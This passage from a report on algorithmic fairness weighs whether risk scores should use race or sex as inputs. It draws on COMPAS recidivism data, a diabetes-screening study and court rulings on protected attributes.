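Every remedy that works in the finance example uses group membership at some stage. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues make the general case for using it openly in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018, revised in 2023). They prove that no group-blind rule makes the best decisions if the protected attribute improves risk estimates for people who otherwise look alike and some people's risks lie close to the cut-off. They assume that everyone agrees on the costs and benefits of a decision.

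The main example outside medicine is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Among people with a score of seven in Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who applies the same cut-off to both therefore holds women to a stricter standard, and a score that took sex into account could protect the public equally well while detaining fewer people.

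Corbett-Davies and colleagues list several serious arguments against using race or sex in a score. Doctors and the public may take a race-specific score as evidence of inherent differences between races, when the causes are probably a mixture of environment and genetics. Sex-specific scores may reduce trust in the courts. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) raises the concern that race-specific models judge individuals by their group's average, and notes that some institutions have removed race from their clinical algorithms. Zink and colleagues, who favour using race in the case they study, warn that doing so can cause harm if the outcome in the training data is biased.

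The benefit may also be smaller than the statistics suggest. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used survey data on about 18,000 US adults. A model based on age and body mass index estimated a 1% risk of diabetes for some Asian patients when about 2% of them had it. Adding ten more features, including family history and income, did not remove such errors. Guidelines recommend screening above a risk of about 1.5%, so the model would miss some Asian patients who ought to be screened.

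But most people are far from the cut-off, so the models with and without race gave the same recommendation to 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. Patients whose recommendation changed were near the point where screening is barely worth its cost, so a wrong decision did them little harm. If screening one person costs $100, adding race to the model is worth about $1.50 per person overall and just under $8 per Asian patient. Coots and colleagues conclude that a good reason for leaving race out, such as keeping patients' trust, could outweigh gains of this size.

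I find this persuasive for screening, but it doesn't apply to most of the decisions in this report's examples. The gains were small because anyone whose risk justified screening could get it. If there were money to screen only half the population, Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would be worth about ten times as much to minority patients. Jobs, university places and often loans are also limited. The argument also holds only if the errors are concentrated near the cut-off. In the finance example, the employer rejects minority engineers who are 80% likely to be talented, far above any sensible cut-off, and the loss to each of them is large.

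The law often settles whether a score may use a protected attribute before any such calculation. In the US, courts closely examine government decisions that classify people by race or sex, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions (*SFFA v. Harvard*). In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a sex-specific risk score in sentencing because it promoted accuracy, though it did not rule on equal protection. Credit-scoring models typically may not use protected attributes, according to Blattner and Nelson. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums. These rulings are some years old, so a data owner should check whether the law has changed. Laws against disparate impact offer the minority applicants little help here, at least where the test compares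 selection rates, because the finance employer selects exactly half of each group.
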